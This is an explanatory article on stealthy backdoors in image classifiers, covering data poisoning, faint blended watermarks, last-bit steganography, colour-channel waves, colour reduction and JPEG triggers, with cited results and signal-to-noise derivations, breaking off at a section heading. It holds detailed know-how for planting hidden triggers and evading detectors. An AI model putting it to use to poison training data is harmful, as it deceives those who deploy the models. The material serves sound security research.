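# Invisible-watermark and single-pixel backdoors in image classifiers

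## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and what makes one stealthy?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog", "stop sign" or the name of an employee. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in the classifier during training. It makes the classifier return a class the attacker picked in advance when a picture contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. On all other pictures, the classifier performs as its owner expects.

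Research on backdoors in neural networks took off in 2017, when two groups described them at about the same time. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) covers the case of a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) covers the case of an insider who can only slip some pictures into the training set. Changing or adding training examples to alter what a model learns is called data poisoning. Some triggers are easy to see, such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign or a pair of glasses on a face. To avoid notice, attackers have either spread a very faint pattern over the whole picture or shrunk the trigger to as little as one pixel.

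### How a classifier learns

To a computer, a colour photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is usually three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A neural network is a long formula that turns those numbers into one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. What the formula computes depends on its weights, adjustable numbers of which a network may have millions. Training is the search for good weights. The trainer gathers images with labels, runs them through the network and scores the result with a loss function, which is large when the predicted probabilities lie far from the labels. An optimisation procedure then shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole set. With images $x_i$, labels $z_i$, network $F$, weights $\Theta$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$,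 training looks for

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i).$$

This expression does not distinguish correct labels from false ones. The usual safeguard is a test on images that the trainer held back. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes how a user who finds the accuracy on unseen data satisfactory assumes that the model will do well on other data too, and deploys it. However, the test can reveal only faults that appear on the images it includes.

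### The attack, step by step

Suppose a website offers 10,000 labelled animal photographs, 1,000 for each of ten animals, and an attacker can edit the collection. The attacker wants any picture with a certain small mark to be classified as the target label, "frog". The attacker adds the mark to 100 photographs from the other nine classes and changes their labels to "frog". A victim downloads the collection, trains a classifier on it normally and tests it. Later, the attacker submits a photograph of a horse with the mark, and the classifier labels it "frog".

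Three numbers describe the attack. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker altered or added, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary images without the trigger. If the victim's test set holds 2,000 photographs, 200 of each animal, and the model gets 1,880 of them right, clean accuracy is 94%. The attack success rate is the share of non-frog test photographs that the model labels "frog" after the attacker adds the mark. If it mislabels 1,710 of the 1,800 this way, the rate is 95%. Photographs of frogs are excluded because "frog" is already the correct answer.

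The model learns the mark because the hundred poisoned photographs have little in common except the mark and the label. Weights that treat the mark as strong evidence for "frog" lower the loss on all hundred at once, and because the mark is absent from the other 9,900 images, those weights barely raise the loss there. Gu and colleagues compare the result to two networks, one that recognises animals and one that looks only for the trigger, joined by a final layer that lets the second overrule the first. The attacker cannot add a second network, since the victim chose the design, but a large network has enough spare capacity for training to fit both jobs into the same weights.

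Measured results look much like the invented ones. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet18, a common network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes. Without poison, the model reached 94.7% clean accuracy. With 5% of the training images poisoned, a small fixed patch gave 94.5% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate, while a second picture blended faintly into the whole image gave 94.3% and 99.8%. With 0.3% poisoned, or 150 of the 50,000 training images, the attack success rate was still 100% for the patch and 94.8% for the blended picture, and clean accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the unpoisoned model.

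Older methods such as random forests and linear support vector machines are also vulnerable to backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports success rates between 96.7% and 100% for such methods on two sets of small greyscale images. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, for a linear model with a fifth of its training data poisoned.

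Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, note that a small poisoning rate makes the backdoor harder to embed, while a large one strengthens it but may reduce the classifier's ordinary performance. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, Tajalli and colleagues found that cutting the rate from 5% to 0.3% lowered the blended trigger's success rate from 98.9% to 73.5%.

### Who the attacker is

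The attacker in the frog example controls only data. Chen and colleagues deliberately assumed a weak attacker of this kind, who does not know the network's design, cannot see the rest of the training data and can add only a few images. In their face-recognition experiments, adding around 50 images to a training set of about 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. The poisoning rate was under 0.01% of the whole set, but the share was much larger for the targeted person. The dataset covered 1,283 people, with fewer than 470 images each on average, so 50 poisoned images would make up roughly a tenth of the training images for an average target.

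If an attacker has access only to the data, the defender can still clean the dataset, choose the training procedure and modify the finished model (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Backdoor Learning*).

An attacker who runs the training, such as a cloud company or the supplier of a ready-made model, is harder to guard against because they can rewrite the loss function or set weights by hand as well as poison the data. In the setting Gu and colleagues describe, the customer fixes the network's design and accepts the model only if it reaches a required accuracy on images the trainer has never seen. The attacker can easily meet both conditions. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who add a penalty to the loss so that the network's internal representations of triggered images resemble those of ordinary ones. One attack that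 Tajalli and colleagues tested writes the backdoor directly into the weights without using poisoned images, so filtering the training data would not catch it. A result obtained with control over training is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by only contributing images.

A third kind of attacker does not interfere with training and can only alter the images given to the finished model. An adversarial example is an input altered after training so that a normally trained model misclassifies it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the targeted version as finding, for an image $x$ and a wrong class $t$, an image $x'$ close to $x$ that the model assigns to $t$. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class will do, so success rates for the two kinds of attack are not comparable.

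Backdoors and adversarial examples can look alike from outside, since in both cases a slightly odd picture gets a wrong answer. But an attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the signal freely, while one who faces an unaltered model has to search for a signal that happens to work. Chen and colleagues contrast their work with earlier research in which attackers computed special glasses, with a new pattern for each wearer, that made an unaltered face-recognition system err. In the backdoor version, the glasses are an ordinary pair from a shop, and the system identifies anyone who wears them as the target person because its training data tied those glasses to that person.

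The model's history is a safer way to distinguish a backdoor trigger from an adversarial change than the number of images affected. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes universal perturbations, which are single adversarial patterns that make an unpoisoned model misclassify most images. Retraining the network from scratch on clean data removes a backdoor, but the new model will have adversarial examples of its own, which Gu and colleagues liken to bugs in a model that nobody tampered with. A changed pixel is therefore the trigger of a single-pixel backdoor if the attacker put it into the training data, but a one-pixel attack if the attacker searched for it afterwards, against an unpoisoned model.

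An attacker who poisons data also has to act twice, putting the pattern in the poisoned training images and again in the image they want misread. NIST therefore calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data, though it also allows for planting the backdoor through the training software. A hidden trigger may thus have to escape notice both times.

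### How large is a change?

Talk of "small" changes needs a measure, and research on images mostly uses three. Carlini and Wagner set them out for adversarial examples, and they apply equally well to triggers. L0 counts the pixels that differ; a pixel counts once, whether one of its colour channels moved or all three. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes,

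$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$. It reflects the total energy of the change.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 255. Changing one pixel by 150 in all three channels gives an L2 size of $\sqrt{3 \times 150^2}$, about 260. Changing every value in the image by 4 gives $\sqrt{3072 \times 4^2}$, about 222.

| Change | L0 (pixels) | L-infinity | L2 |
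|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, by 150 in each channel | 1 | 150 | about 260 |
| Every value, by 4 | 1,024 | 4 | about 222 |

The two changes have similar energy but look very different. The first is an isolated dot, which would stand out in a clear sky but might go unnoticed in gravel. The second moves each value by less than 2% of its range and leaves no distinct spot. If every value moved by 5 instead of 4, the faint change would have an L2 size of about 277, larger than the dot's.

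The three measures also don't capture how the changes are arranged. Raising every pixel value by 4 makes the picture slightly brighter, while raising half of them by 4 and lowering the other half by 4 adds a fine texture, but all three measures give both changes the same size. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and researchers have added image-quality scores meant to come closer.

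Which of two real triggers counts as fainter can also depend on how the change is measured. Tajalli and colleagues report sizes with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, their patch had an average L2 size of 2.84 and the blended picture 4.92, so the patch was the smaller change by energy. The blend was smaller by largest single change, at 0.191 compared with 0.811 for the patch.

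A faint, spread-out trigger is called a watermark trigger, where "watermark" means a hidden signal that activates a backdoor. The word can also mean a mark that proves ownership, such as an identifier hidden in an image (surveyed in *Data Hiding with Deep Learning* by Wang, Byrnes and colleagues, 2021) or a behaviour that a developer builds into a model to recognise stolen copies.

### The parts of stealth

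Li and colleagues write concealment into the attacker's objective. With trigger $t$, weights $w$, training set $D_t$ and the subset $D_s$ that the attacker poisons, the attacker wants

$$\min_{t,w}\; R_s(D_t - D_s) + \lambda_1 R_b(D_s) + \lambda_2 R_p(D_s).$$

Here $R_s$ is the error rate on ordinary images, $R_b$ is the rate at which triggered images fail to get the attacker's label, and $R_p$ is the rate at which a person or a program recognises a poisoned image as malicious. The two $\lambda$ factors weight attack success and concealment. When $\lambda_2 = 0$, concealment has no weight, so the formula covers a plain visible patch. $R_p$ only measures whether an image is recognised as malicious, but a defender can look for signs of a backdoor in several places.

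Most obviously, a stealthy backdoor's training images should look normal to anyone who browses them. The trigger's strength can differ between training and use. For Narcissus, one of the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the largest change to a value was about 16 levels out of 255 in the training images and about 48 in the images used to set off the backdoor. The training figure alone therefore understates the trigger's strength in use by a factor of three.

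A wrong label can also expose a poisoned image. In the frog example, a reviewer can see that a horse is labelled "frog" without noticing any faint marks. Li and colleagues observe that most attacks with invisible triggers share this weakness, because the poisoned images seem mislabelled. Clean-label attacks address this by ensuring that every poisoned image keeps a label that looks correct.

Poisoned images that pass inspection individually may still stand out as a group. They might share an identical value at one pixel, or make one class unusually large. They can also cluster in the network's features, the numbers that its last layer turns into class probabilities. Tajalli and colleagues scored how cleanly poisoned and ordinary images separate in these features, on a scale where 1 means complete separation. The visible patch scored 0.507 on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning. BppAttack, whose trigger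 slightly coarsens the colours and has less than a fifth of the patch's L2 size, scored 0.500, so it was almost as separable as the patch despite being nearly invisible. Xu and colleagues suspect that a trigger which alters the pixels less must rely on more influential features to work, but the evidence is mixed. WaNet, which warps the image slightly, also changes pixels less than the patch does, yet it scored 0.382.

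Last, the trained model has to pass its tests. Accuracy tests on held-out images are easy to pass, as the clean-accuracy figures show, because images without the trigger don't activate the backdoor. Passing an inspection of the weights is harder. Xu and colleagues ran twelve attacks against seventeen defences and found that methods that inspect or repair the weights could undo attacks designed to be invisible in the image or in the features.

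An attack that leaves little trace in one of these places may still leave a large one in another. Tajalli and colleagues compared 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, and no attack left the smallest trace everywhere. The average rank correlation between the trace in the image and the trace in the features was −0.09. Between the image and the weights it was −0.28, so attacks that left smaller traces in the image left, if anything, somewhat larger ones in the weights.

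Low readings can also occur because the model has barely learned the backdoor. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, BppAttack at a 0.3% poisoning rate left hardly any trace in one of the two main feature measurements, but its attack success rate was only 4.7%.

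## How does a faint watermark over the whole image become a trigger?

The simplest way to spread a trigger over a whole picture is to mix a second picture into it. Chen and colleagues named this method blended injection. Given an ordinary image $x$ and a pattern $k$ of the same size, the attacker computes

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x,$$

where the blend ratio $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The formula applies to each colour value separately. Suppose a value in the photograph is 120 and the pattern has 250 at the same place. With $\alpha = 0.02$ the result is 122.6, a shift of less than three levels. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it is 146. The shift equals $\alpha(k-x)$, so it disappears where pattern and picture happen to agree, and it can never exceed $255\alpha$, which is about 5 levels at a ratio of 0.02 and 51 at 0.2.

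The attacker chooses the blend ratio twice, once for the training images and once for the images that will later set off the backdoor. A weak blend suits training because people may browse the dataset and delete anything odd. A stronger blend is less risky after training, because the attacker decides when to submit an image and the machine receiving it may be unattended. In every setting that Chen and colleagues tried, a higher ratio in these later images also gave a higher success rate.

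### The face-recognition experiment

Chen and colleagues tested blending on the dataset of about 600,000 face images described earlier. They trained a nine-layer network called DeepID from scratch on colour images of 47 by 55 pixels. They tested two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise with each value drawn uniformly from 0 to 255. For each attack, they blended one pattern into face images from outside the training set, labelled the results as a randomly chosen target person and added them to the training data. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability above 85%.

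| Pattern | Blend in training | Poisoned images | Success at 0.1 in use | Success at 0.2 in use | Success at 0.5 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | – |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Random | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| Random | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Random | 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.2% | 93.2% | 100% |

The paper's best-known result, a success rate above 97% from 115 poisoned images, is in the fourth row. It depends on blending in the noise at 0.2 in training and 0.5 in use. At 0.5, half of every colour value comes from the noise, so the image that triggers the backdoor is no longer faintly marked. With 0.2 at both stages, the same 115 images gave 53.7%. The attacker needed ten times as many poisoned images to get above 90% at that strength.

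The 115 images made up less than 0.02% of the training set, but a far larger share of the target person's images. Training drew 90 images per person in each pass through the data, and for an average target about 18 of those would have been poisoned. Accuracy on clean images was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for the unpoisoned network, and other patterns did not trigger the backdoor.

The cartoon worked at a training blend ten times weaker than the random pattern's. At a blend of 0.2, Chen and colleagues could make out the cartoon but found the random pattern hard to notice. Which pattern is easier to learn depends on the network. They repeated the test on VGG-Face, a network already trained on 2.6 million other face images, and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data. The cartoon, at 0.05 in training and 0.2 in use, needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 92.7%. The random pattern,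 still at 0.2 in training and 0.5 in use, needed only 11 to reach 99.9%.

### Why a network can pick up what the eye misses

A faint pattern changes each pixel value very little, but it changes thousands of them. A detector matched to the pattern can add up these small changes.

Let an image have $d$ colour values, and let $x_i$ be the distance of value $i$ from the average. These distances have a typical size, or spread, of $\sigma$. The attacker adds $\varepsilon$ times a random pattern $p$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. A matching filter multiplies each value by the pattern's sign at that place and sums the results:

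$$\sum_i p_i(x_i + \varepsilon p_i) = \sum_i p_i x_i + \varepsilon d.$$

The second term is the trigger's contribution. Since $p_i^2$ is always 1, every place adds $\varepsilon$ and nothing cancels. The first term comes from the picture. Its values enter with random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a remainder of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

$$\frac{\varepsilon d}{\sigma\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}.$$

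If the trigger changes each value by 4 levels and the picture's own values have a spread of 60, the trigger is 15 times smaller than the picture's variation at any single place. When the filter sums over a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the trigger's contribution is about 3.7 times the spread of the picture's contribution. At 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, it is about 26 times. If the filter reports a trigger whenever the sum exceeds half of $\varepsilon d$, it is wrong on roughly 3% of the small images, with or without the trigger, and on practically none of the large ones.

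A person sees edges, shapes and patches of colour in a picture, and a shift of 4 levels that flips sign from one place to the next forms none of these. A neural network is built from weighted sums, so training can in principle find weights that follow the pattern. An attacker can also train with a weak blend and use a stronger one in the attack, because once the network has weights that respond to the pattern, a stronger copy pushes the sum further past the point at which the answer changes. Blending also dims the original picture, so raising the blend ratio from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the signal-to-noise ratio fourfold.

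This is an idealisation, because the filter knows the pattern in advance and a network has to learn it from poisoned images that also contain ordinary pictures. Suppose the network formed its filter by averaging $n$ poisoned images. Some of each picture would remain in the average, and if the values were independent the ratio would shrink by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon^2}}.$$

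For a change of 4 and a spread of 60, the factor is 1.4 with 225 poisoned images and 3.2 with 25. An attacker who halves the trigger's strength needs four times as many poisoned images to keep the factor the same.

Real networks also perform much worse than the ideal filter. An image classifier usually slides small filters across the picture and then pools their responses, which is a poor way to compare thousands of exact positions with a stored pattern. For Chen and colleagues' random pattern at a blend of 0.2, the formula gives a ratio of about 27 if the faces have a spread of 60. An ideal filter would almost never miss such a trigger, but the network trained on 115 poisoned images recognised it about half the time. The formula is therefore better treated as a measure of the evidence in the image than as a forecast of the success rate.

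Covering more of the picture seems to help. In a variant of the attack, Chen and colleagues replaced the full-size pattern with glasses, which they blended into the training faces at a ratio of 0.2 and then used at full strength. With 57 poisoned images, purple sunglasses gave a success rate above 90%, while large black-framed reading glasses gave 7.25%. They suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they change a larger area around the eyes.

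### Random specks and the effect of resolution

*Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) builds a trigger close to the random pattern in the derivation. A cryptographic random-number generator picks $+m$ or $-m$ for each entry of a small grid, separately for red, green and blue. The attacker enlarges the grid by repeating each entry over a block of pixels, mirrors it from left to right and adds it to the image, leaving a margin untouched. The blocks help the pattern survive blurring, and the mirroring lets it survive the left-right flips that trainers often apply.

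Their analysis, like the one above, uses a single weighted sum with a threshold halfway. Before any allowance for repetition, it gives a minimum strength of

$$m \ge 2z\sqrt{\frac{C}{M}},$$

where $M$ is the number of values the trigger covers, $C$ is the average squared pixel value and $z$ depends on the success rate wanted (about 3.1 for 99.9%). The required strength falls with the square root of the number of values, so a large image can hold a fainter trigger. This is the same scaling as in the ratio $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}/\sigma$. The main difference is that $C$ includes the image's average brightness, which a filter can subtract, so the paper's formula is more pessimistic on that point.

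The theory gave a minimum strength of 2.94 levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on a set of Belgian traffic signs at 224 by 224 pixels. The experiments used strengths of 4 and 3, respectively. With 5% of the training images poisoned, five random triggers on the traffic signs reached success rates between 97.3% and 98.7%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points.

These experiments show that the trigger works, but they provide little evidence about the predicted effect of resolution. Based on image size alone, the theory implies that the traffic signs need a pattern about seven times weaker than CIFAR-10 does, but the experiments used nearly equal strengths. The figure of 0.12 is also smaller than one level, the smallest amount by which a stored pixel value can change.

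Both theoretical minimums also include a reduction for repeated blocks, which cuts the required strength by a factor of nearly 6 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on the traffic signs. This reduction looks too large. Repeating a plus or minus sign over 16 pixels adds the image content of 16 pixels along with 16 copies of the signal. If pixels are independent, as the analysis assumes, the ratio of signal to image content stays the same. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels are alike, so the ratio gets worse. Without the reduction, the minimums would be about 17 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on the traffic signs. A strength of 4 on CIFAR-10 could still succeed, because a network can ignore average brightness and because the measured success rates were below the 99.9% for which the minimum was calculated.

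Other evidence also suggests that larger images don't automatically make the attack easier. In Tajalli and colleagues' comparison, a blended picture at a 0.3% poisoning rate worked less well on Imagenette's larger photographs than on CIFAR-10. Imagenette is a much smaller collection, so the same rate gives the network far fewer poisoned images to learn from.

### Fitting the pattern to a model

An attacker can also compute a pattern that a network is already sensitive to. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) compares this approach with a fixed design. The fixed mask slightly raises the intensity of small regions in a regular array. The adaptive mask starts from a trained network, a source class and a target class. For each of a set of source-class images, a search finds a small change that moves the image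 towards the boundary with the target class. The search combines these changes into one mask that works for many images.

Computed this way, the mask resembles a universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern that fools an unpoisoned model, so it starts with an advantage over random noise. The attacker then adds it to training images with the target label, and the victim's network learns to associate it with that class.

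Liao and colleagues considered attackers ranging from those who know the victim's network and training data to those who know neither. Attackers who know neither collect similar images and compute the mask on a substitute network. Even then, the success rate exceeded 90% with around 1% of the data poisoned, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. These attacks make the network misclassify images from one chosen class as another, which is easier than making it misclassify images from every class as the target.

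Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, looked inside the network for a pattern. They took a finished model and found the unit in its second-to-last layer with the largest weight towards the target class. Starting from random noise $\delta$, they adjusted the noise to excite that unit while keeping the noise small. With $A(\delta)$ for the unit's response and $\delta_0$ for the starting noise, they minimised

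$$\theta\,\|A(\delta) - 10\,A(\delta_0)\|_2 + \lambda\|\delta\|_p.$$

The first term sets a target of ten times the original response. The second is a regularisation term that penalises the size of the noise, measured by the L2, L0 or L-infinity norm depending on $p$. The two terms conflict, so the procedure first concentrates on raising the response and then on shrinking the noise. The L2 version leaves a weak pattern spread over the image, while the L0 version concentrates the change in a few pixels.

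The attacker adds the finished pattern to training images from any class, gives them the target label and retrains the model. At a 5% poisoning rate, five passes through the data were enough. The L2 version's success rate exceeded 90% at every size tested on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, it passed 80% only when the pattern's L2 size exceeded 9, in a tested range of 1 to 10. The attacker needs the model to compute the pattern and to retrain, but doesn't need the original training data.

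### Text in the last bits

Li, Xue and colleagues based their other attack on steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking file. A computer stores each colour value as eight binary digits, or bits. Overwriting the last bit changes the value by at most one level. The attacker converts a string of text into bits and writes them in order over the last bits of the image's colour values. If the text is too long to fit, the remaining bits overwrite the second-to-last bits.

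The text in the experiments was "Apple" repeated 100 times, which is 500 characters, or 4,000 bits. On a CIFAR-10 image, these fill the last bit of all 3,072 values and the second-to-last bit of 928. No value changes by more than three levels, and many don't change because they already end in the right bits. The changes therefore differ between images, but every poisoned image ends up with the same last bits.

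A matching filter applied to raw pixel values would detect the watermark poorly. Fixing the last bit amounts to adding a pattern with a strength of half a level, and even with the extra bits the signal-to-noise ratio is only about 0.7 when pixel values have a spread of 60. A network can do better by subtracting neighbouring pixels from each other. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so subtraction removes much of the picture and leaves more of the pattern.

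The training results are consistent with a weak signal of this kind. On CIFAR-10, the model took 300 passes through the data to learn a 200-character text, but only 11 to learn a 600-character text. In a test on handwritten digits, one pairing of source and target class reached only 68%, although many others did much better.

Li, Xue and colleagues also ran a control on the German traffic signs, relabelling images from one class as another with and without the hidden text. Success rates for three pairs of signs ranged from 92.6% to 98.9% with the text, but from 0% to 2.1% with the changed labels alone. The network had therefore learned to respond to the text.

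Because the trigger depends on the exact bits, a defender can disable it by replacing the last bits with random ones, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out.

### Fine waves in the colour channels

Another way to hide a pattern is to put it where human vision is weak and photographs contain little detail. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) did this in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* with the FTrojan attack, which first converts the image from red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, U and V. People are less sensitive to small changes in the colour channels than in the brightness channel.

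Next, the attack divides each colour channel into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples. The attacker adds a fixed amount to the strength of one medium and one fine wave, then reverses the transform and converts the image back. Because these steps are additions and weighted sums, the result is nearly the same as adding one fixed pattern to every image. The attacker can compute that pattern once and reuse it.

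The choice of waves is a compromise, because very fine waves are hard to see but blurring can erase them, while broader waves survive blurring but can leave visible blotches. On CIFAR-10, the reported image-quality score corresponds to a typical change of about 2.3 levels per value.

The attack lowers $\sigma$ in the earlier ratio instead of raising $\varepsilon$. Photographs usually vary less in colour than in brightness and have little energy in their finest waves, so a faint addition there competes with less natural variation. Consistent with this, success fell from 99.97% to 95.99% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.25% to 92.05% on the German traffic signs when the researchers put the same kind of waves into the red, green and blue channels. The low natural variation can also help detectors that examine an image's frequencies find the addition.

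FTrojan needs access only to training data. At a 5% poisoning rate, it succeeded on 99.4% of photographs from a 16-class subset of ImageNet and on 99.8% of face images from a set of 60 people. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about one percentage point across the five datasets tested. A 0.1% poisoning rate was enough for a high success rate on CIFAR-10.

### Rules instead of patterns

A trigger can also be a processing step that the attacker applies to every picture. The pixel changes then depend on the picture, and the network has to recognise the traces the step leaves. Other attacks compute a separate trigger for each image.

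Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reduced the number of available colours. An ordinary image has 256 levels per colour channel, and their default setting leaves 32, the number that five bits can express. The rule is

$$T(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{255}\times 31\right)}{31}\times 255.$$

Rounding changes a value of 120 to about 123. The remaining levels are a little over 8 apart, so rounding alone changes a value by at most about 4. Rounding can create visible bands in a smooth sky, so the attack adds dithering, which spreads each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours and keeps the average colour of a small area close to the original.

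Such small traces are hard to learn. Wang, Zhai and Ma report that training with the usual loss has trouble converging, so their method changes the training itself, which requires full control of it. They generate adversarial examples that push images towards the target label and use them as counterexamples, so that the network learns to ignore other small disturbances and respond to the reduced colours.

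With that control, the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on four datasets when all triggered images were meant to receive the same label. It still worked with six bits per channel but weakened at seven, where rounding changes a value by only about one level. The "injection rate" in Wang, Zhai and Ma's experiments is the share of training steps spent on triggered images, so it isn't comparable with a poisoning rate.

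Everyday software can also produce a trigger. *Everyone Can Attack* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses lossy compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding detail that people rarely miss. JPEG, the most familiar format, rounds off the strengths of wave patterns in small blocks of the image, leaving slight distortions across the whole picture. To poison an image, the attacker saves it as a JPEG and changes its label, without having to design a trigger or know anything about machine learning.

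With the default compression and 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on the German traffic signs and 88% of the time on handwritten digits. Stronger compression makes the trigger stronger. At a quality setting of 30 out of 100, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time with about 50 poisoned images, or 0.1% of CIFAR-10.

The backdoor can also respond to a related image format. On CIFAR-10, a network poisoned with images in WebP, a newer format, gave the target label to 92% of JPEG images. A network poisoned with JPEG images gave it to 41% of WebP images. Yang and colleagues think this is because WebP leaves smaller distortions, so a network that has learned to detect them can also detect JPEG's larger ones.

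A trigger this common could expose the attack. A deployed classifier would probably receive many ordinary JPEG files, and if those also set off the backdoor, its owner would soon notice the errors. The clean-accuracy test on CIFAR-10 did not check for this, because it used the images without lossy compression. The results on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces stored as JPEGs, suggest a partial solution. There the attacker compressed the images a second time. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, while accuracy on the once-compressed originals was 80%, about the same as for other attacks on that dataset. The network had evidently learned to distinguish images compressed twice from those compressed once.

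### Which triggers need control of training?

Reported success rates on CIFAR-10 are high for all these methods, but the attackers had very different powers.

| Trigger | Attacker's role in the experiment | Poisoning rate | Success on CIFAR-10 (chosen class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random specks, Wang, Zhao and colleagues | Runs the training | 5% | 95.3–97.6% |
| Text in the last bits, Li, Xue and colleagues | Retrains a finished model | 4% of one class, or 0.4% of the whole set | 96.6% |
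| Noise with an L2 penalty, Li, Xue and colleagues | Inspects and retrains a finished model | 5% | Above 90% |
| Waves in the colour channels, Wang, Yao and colleagues | Supplies data only | 5% | 99.97% |
| Reduced colours, Wang, Zhai and Ma | Controls data, loss and training | Not comparable | 99.91% |
| JPEG compression, Yang and colleagues | Supplies data only | 1% | 100% |

An experiment can give the attacker more control than the trigger requires. In the random-speck experiment, a dishonest cloud company trains the model, but it only adds poisoned images and then trains in a standard way, so someone who could only contribute data might get a similar result. This is less certain for the hidden text, because Li, Xue and colleagues chose a small batch size and a small learning rate to help the network learn it, and a victim might choose different settings. Li, Xue and colleagues also argue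 that an already trained model has trouble learning the fixed mask used by Liao and colleagues, which would limit that mask to models trained from scratch.

Reduced colours depend most on the attacker's control, since the method includes its own training procedure.

The percentages also come from different networks, training schedules and poisoning rates, so small gaps between rows mean little. These conditions can affect results greatly. BppAttack reaches 99.91% in the table, but it nearly failed on Tiny-ImageNet at a 0.3% poisoning rate in a 2026 comparison by Tajalli and colleagues, which tested blending and BppAttack on the same datasets at the same poisoning rates.

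## What changes when every image gets its own trigger?

Averaging many images can reveal a fixed pattern that is too faint to see in any one of them. Suppose an attacker adds the same pattern, at a strength of 4 levels, to 2,500 images. An analyst who suspects those images can average them and subtract the average of a much larger set of similar, ordinary images. The pattern keeps its strength of 4 because it is the same in every image, while the differences between the pictures mostly cancel. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 60, the remaining variation is about $60/\sqrt{2500} = 1.2$ levels, so the pattern stands out. If only some of the suspected images are poisoned, the pattern in the average is proportionally weaker.

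A defender who has no poisoned images can search the trained model for one small change that turns almost any picture into the same class. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, argue that this defence and several others succeed mainly because every poisoned image contains the same trigger. They call an attack sample-specific if the triggers in any two different images differ. With $G$ for the procedure that poisons an image and $T(G(x))$ for the trigger in the result, the condition is

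$$T(G(x_i)) \neq T(G(x_j)) \quad \text{whenever } x_i \neq x_j.$$

If the changes in the example above had unrelated random signs in each image, averaging would shrink them from 4 levels to about $4/\sqrt{2500} = 0.08$, far below what remains of the pictures.

### How a network can learn a trigger that keeps changing

The pixel changes can vary between images as long as the rule that produces them stays the same. For example, an attacker could divide a 32-by-32 greyscale image into 256 two-by-two blocks and require the four values in each block to add up to an even number. Where the sum is odd, the attacker raises or lowers one randomly chosen value by 1. About half the blocks need a change, and which ones depends on the image. Over many images, these changes average close to zero. Yet all 256 sums are even in every poisoned image, which would practically never happen in an ordinary one.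 A program that checks the sums can therefore recognise a poisoned image without knowing which values the attacker changed.

A neural network would have great difficulty learning this rule, because training proceeds by small improvements and a filter that is nearly right about odd and even sums is no better than a wrong one. Practical attacks need rules that leave traces a network can learn gradually, as colour reduction and JPEG compression do.

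Training also doesn't favour the attacker's rule over any other pattern in the data. If the poisoned images happen to share a simpler feature, the network may learn that feature instead, and the defender again has something constant to look for.

### A hidden message in each image

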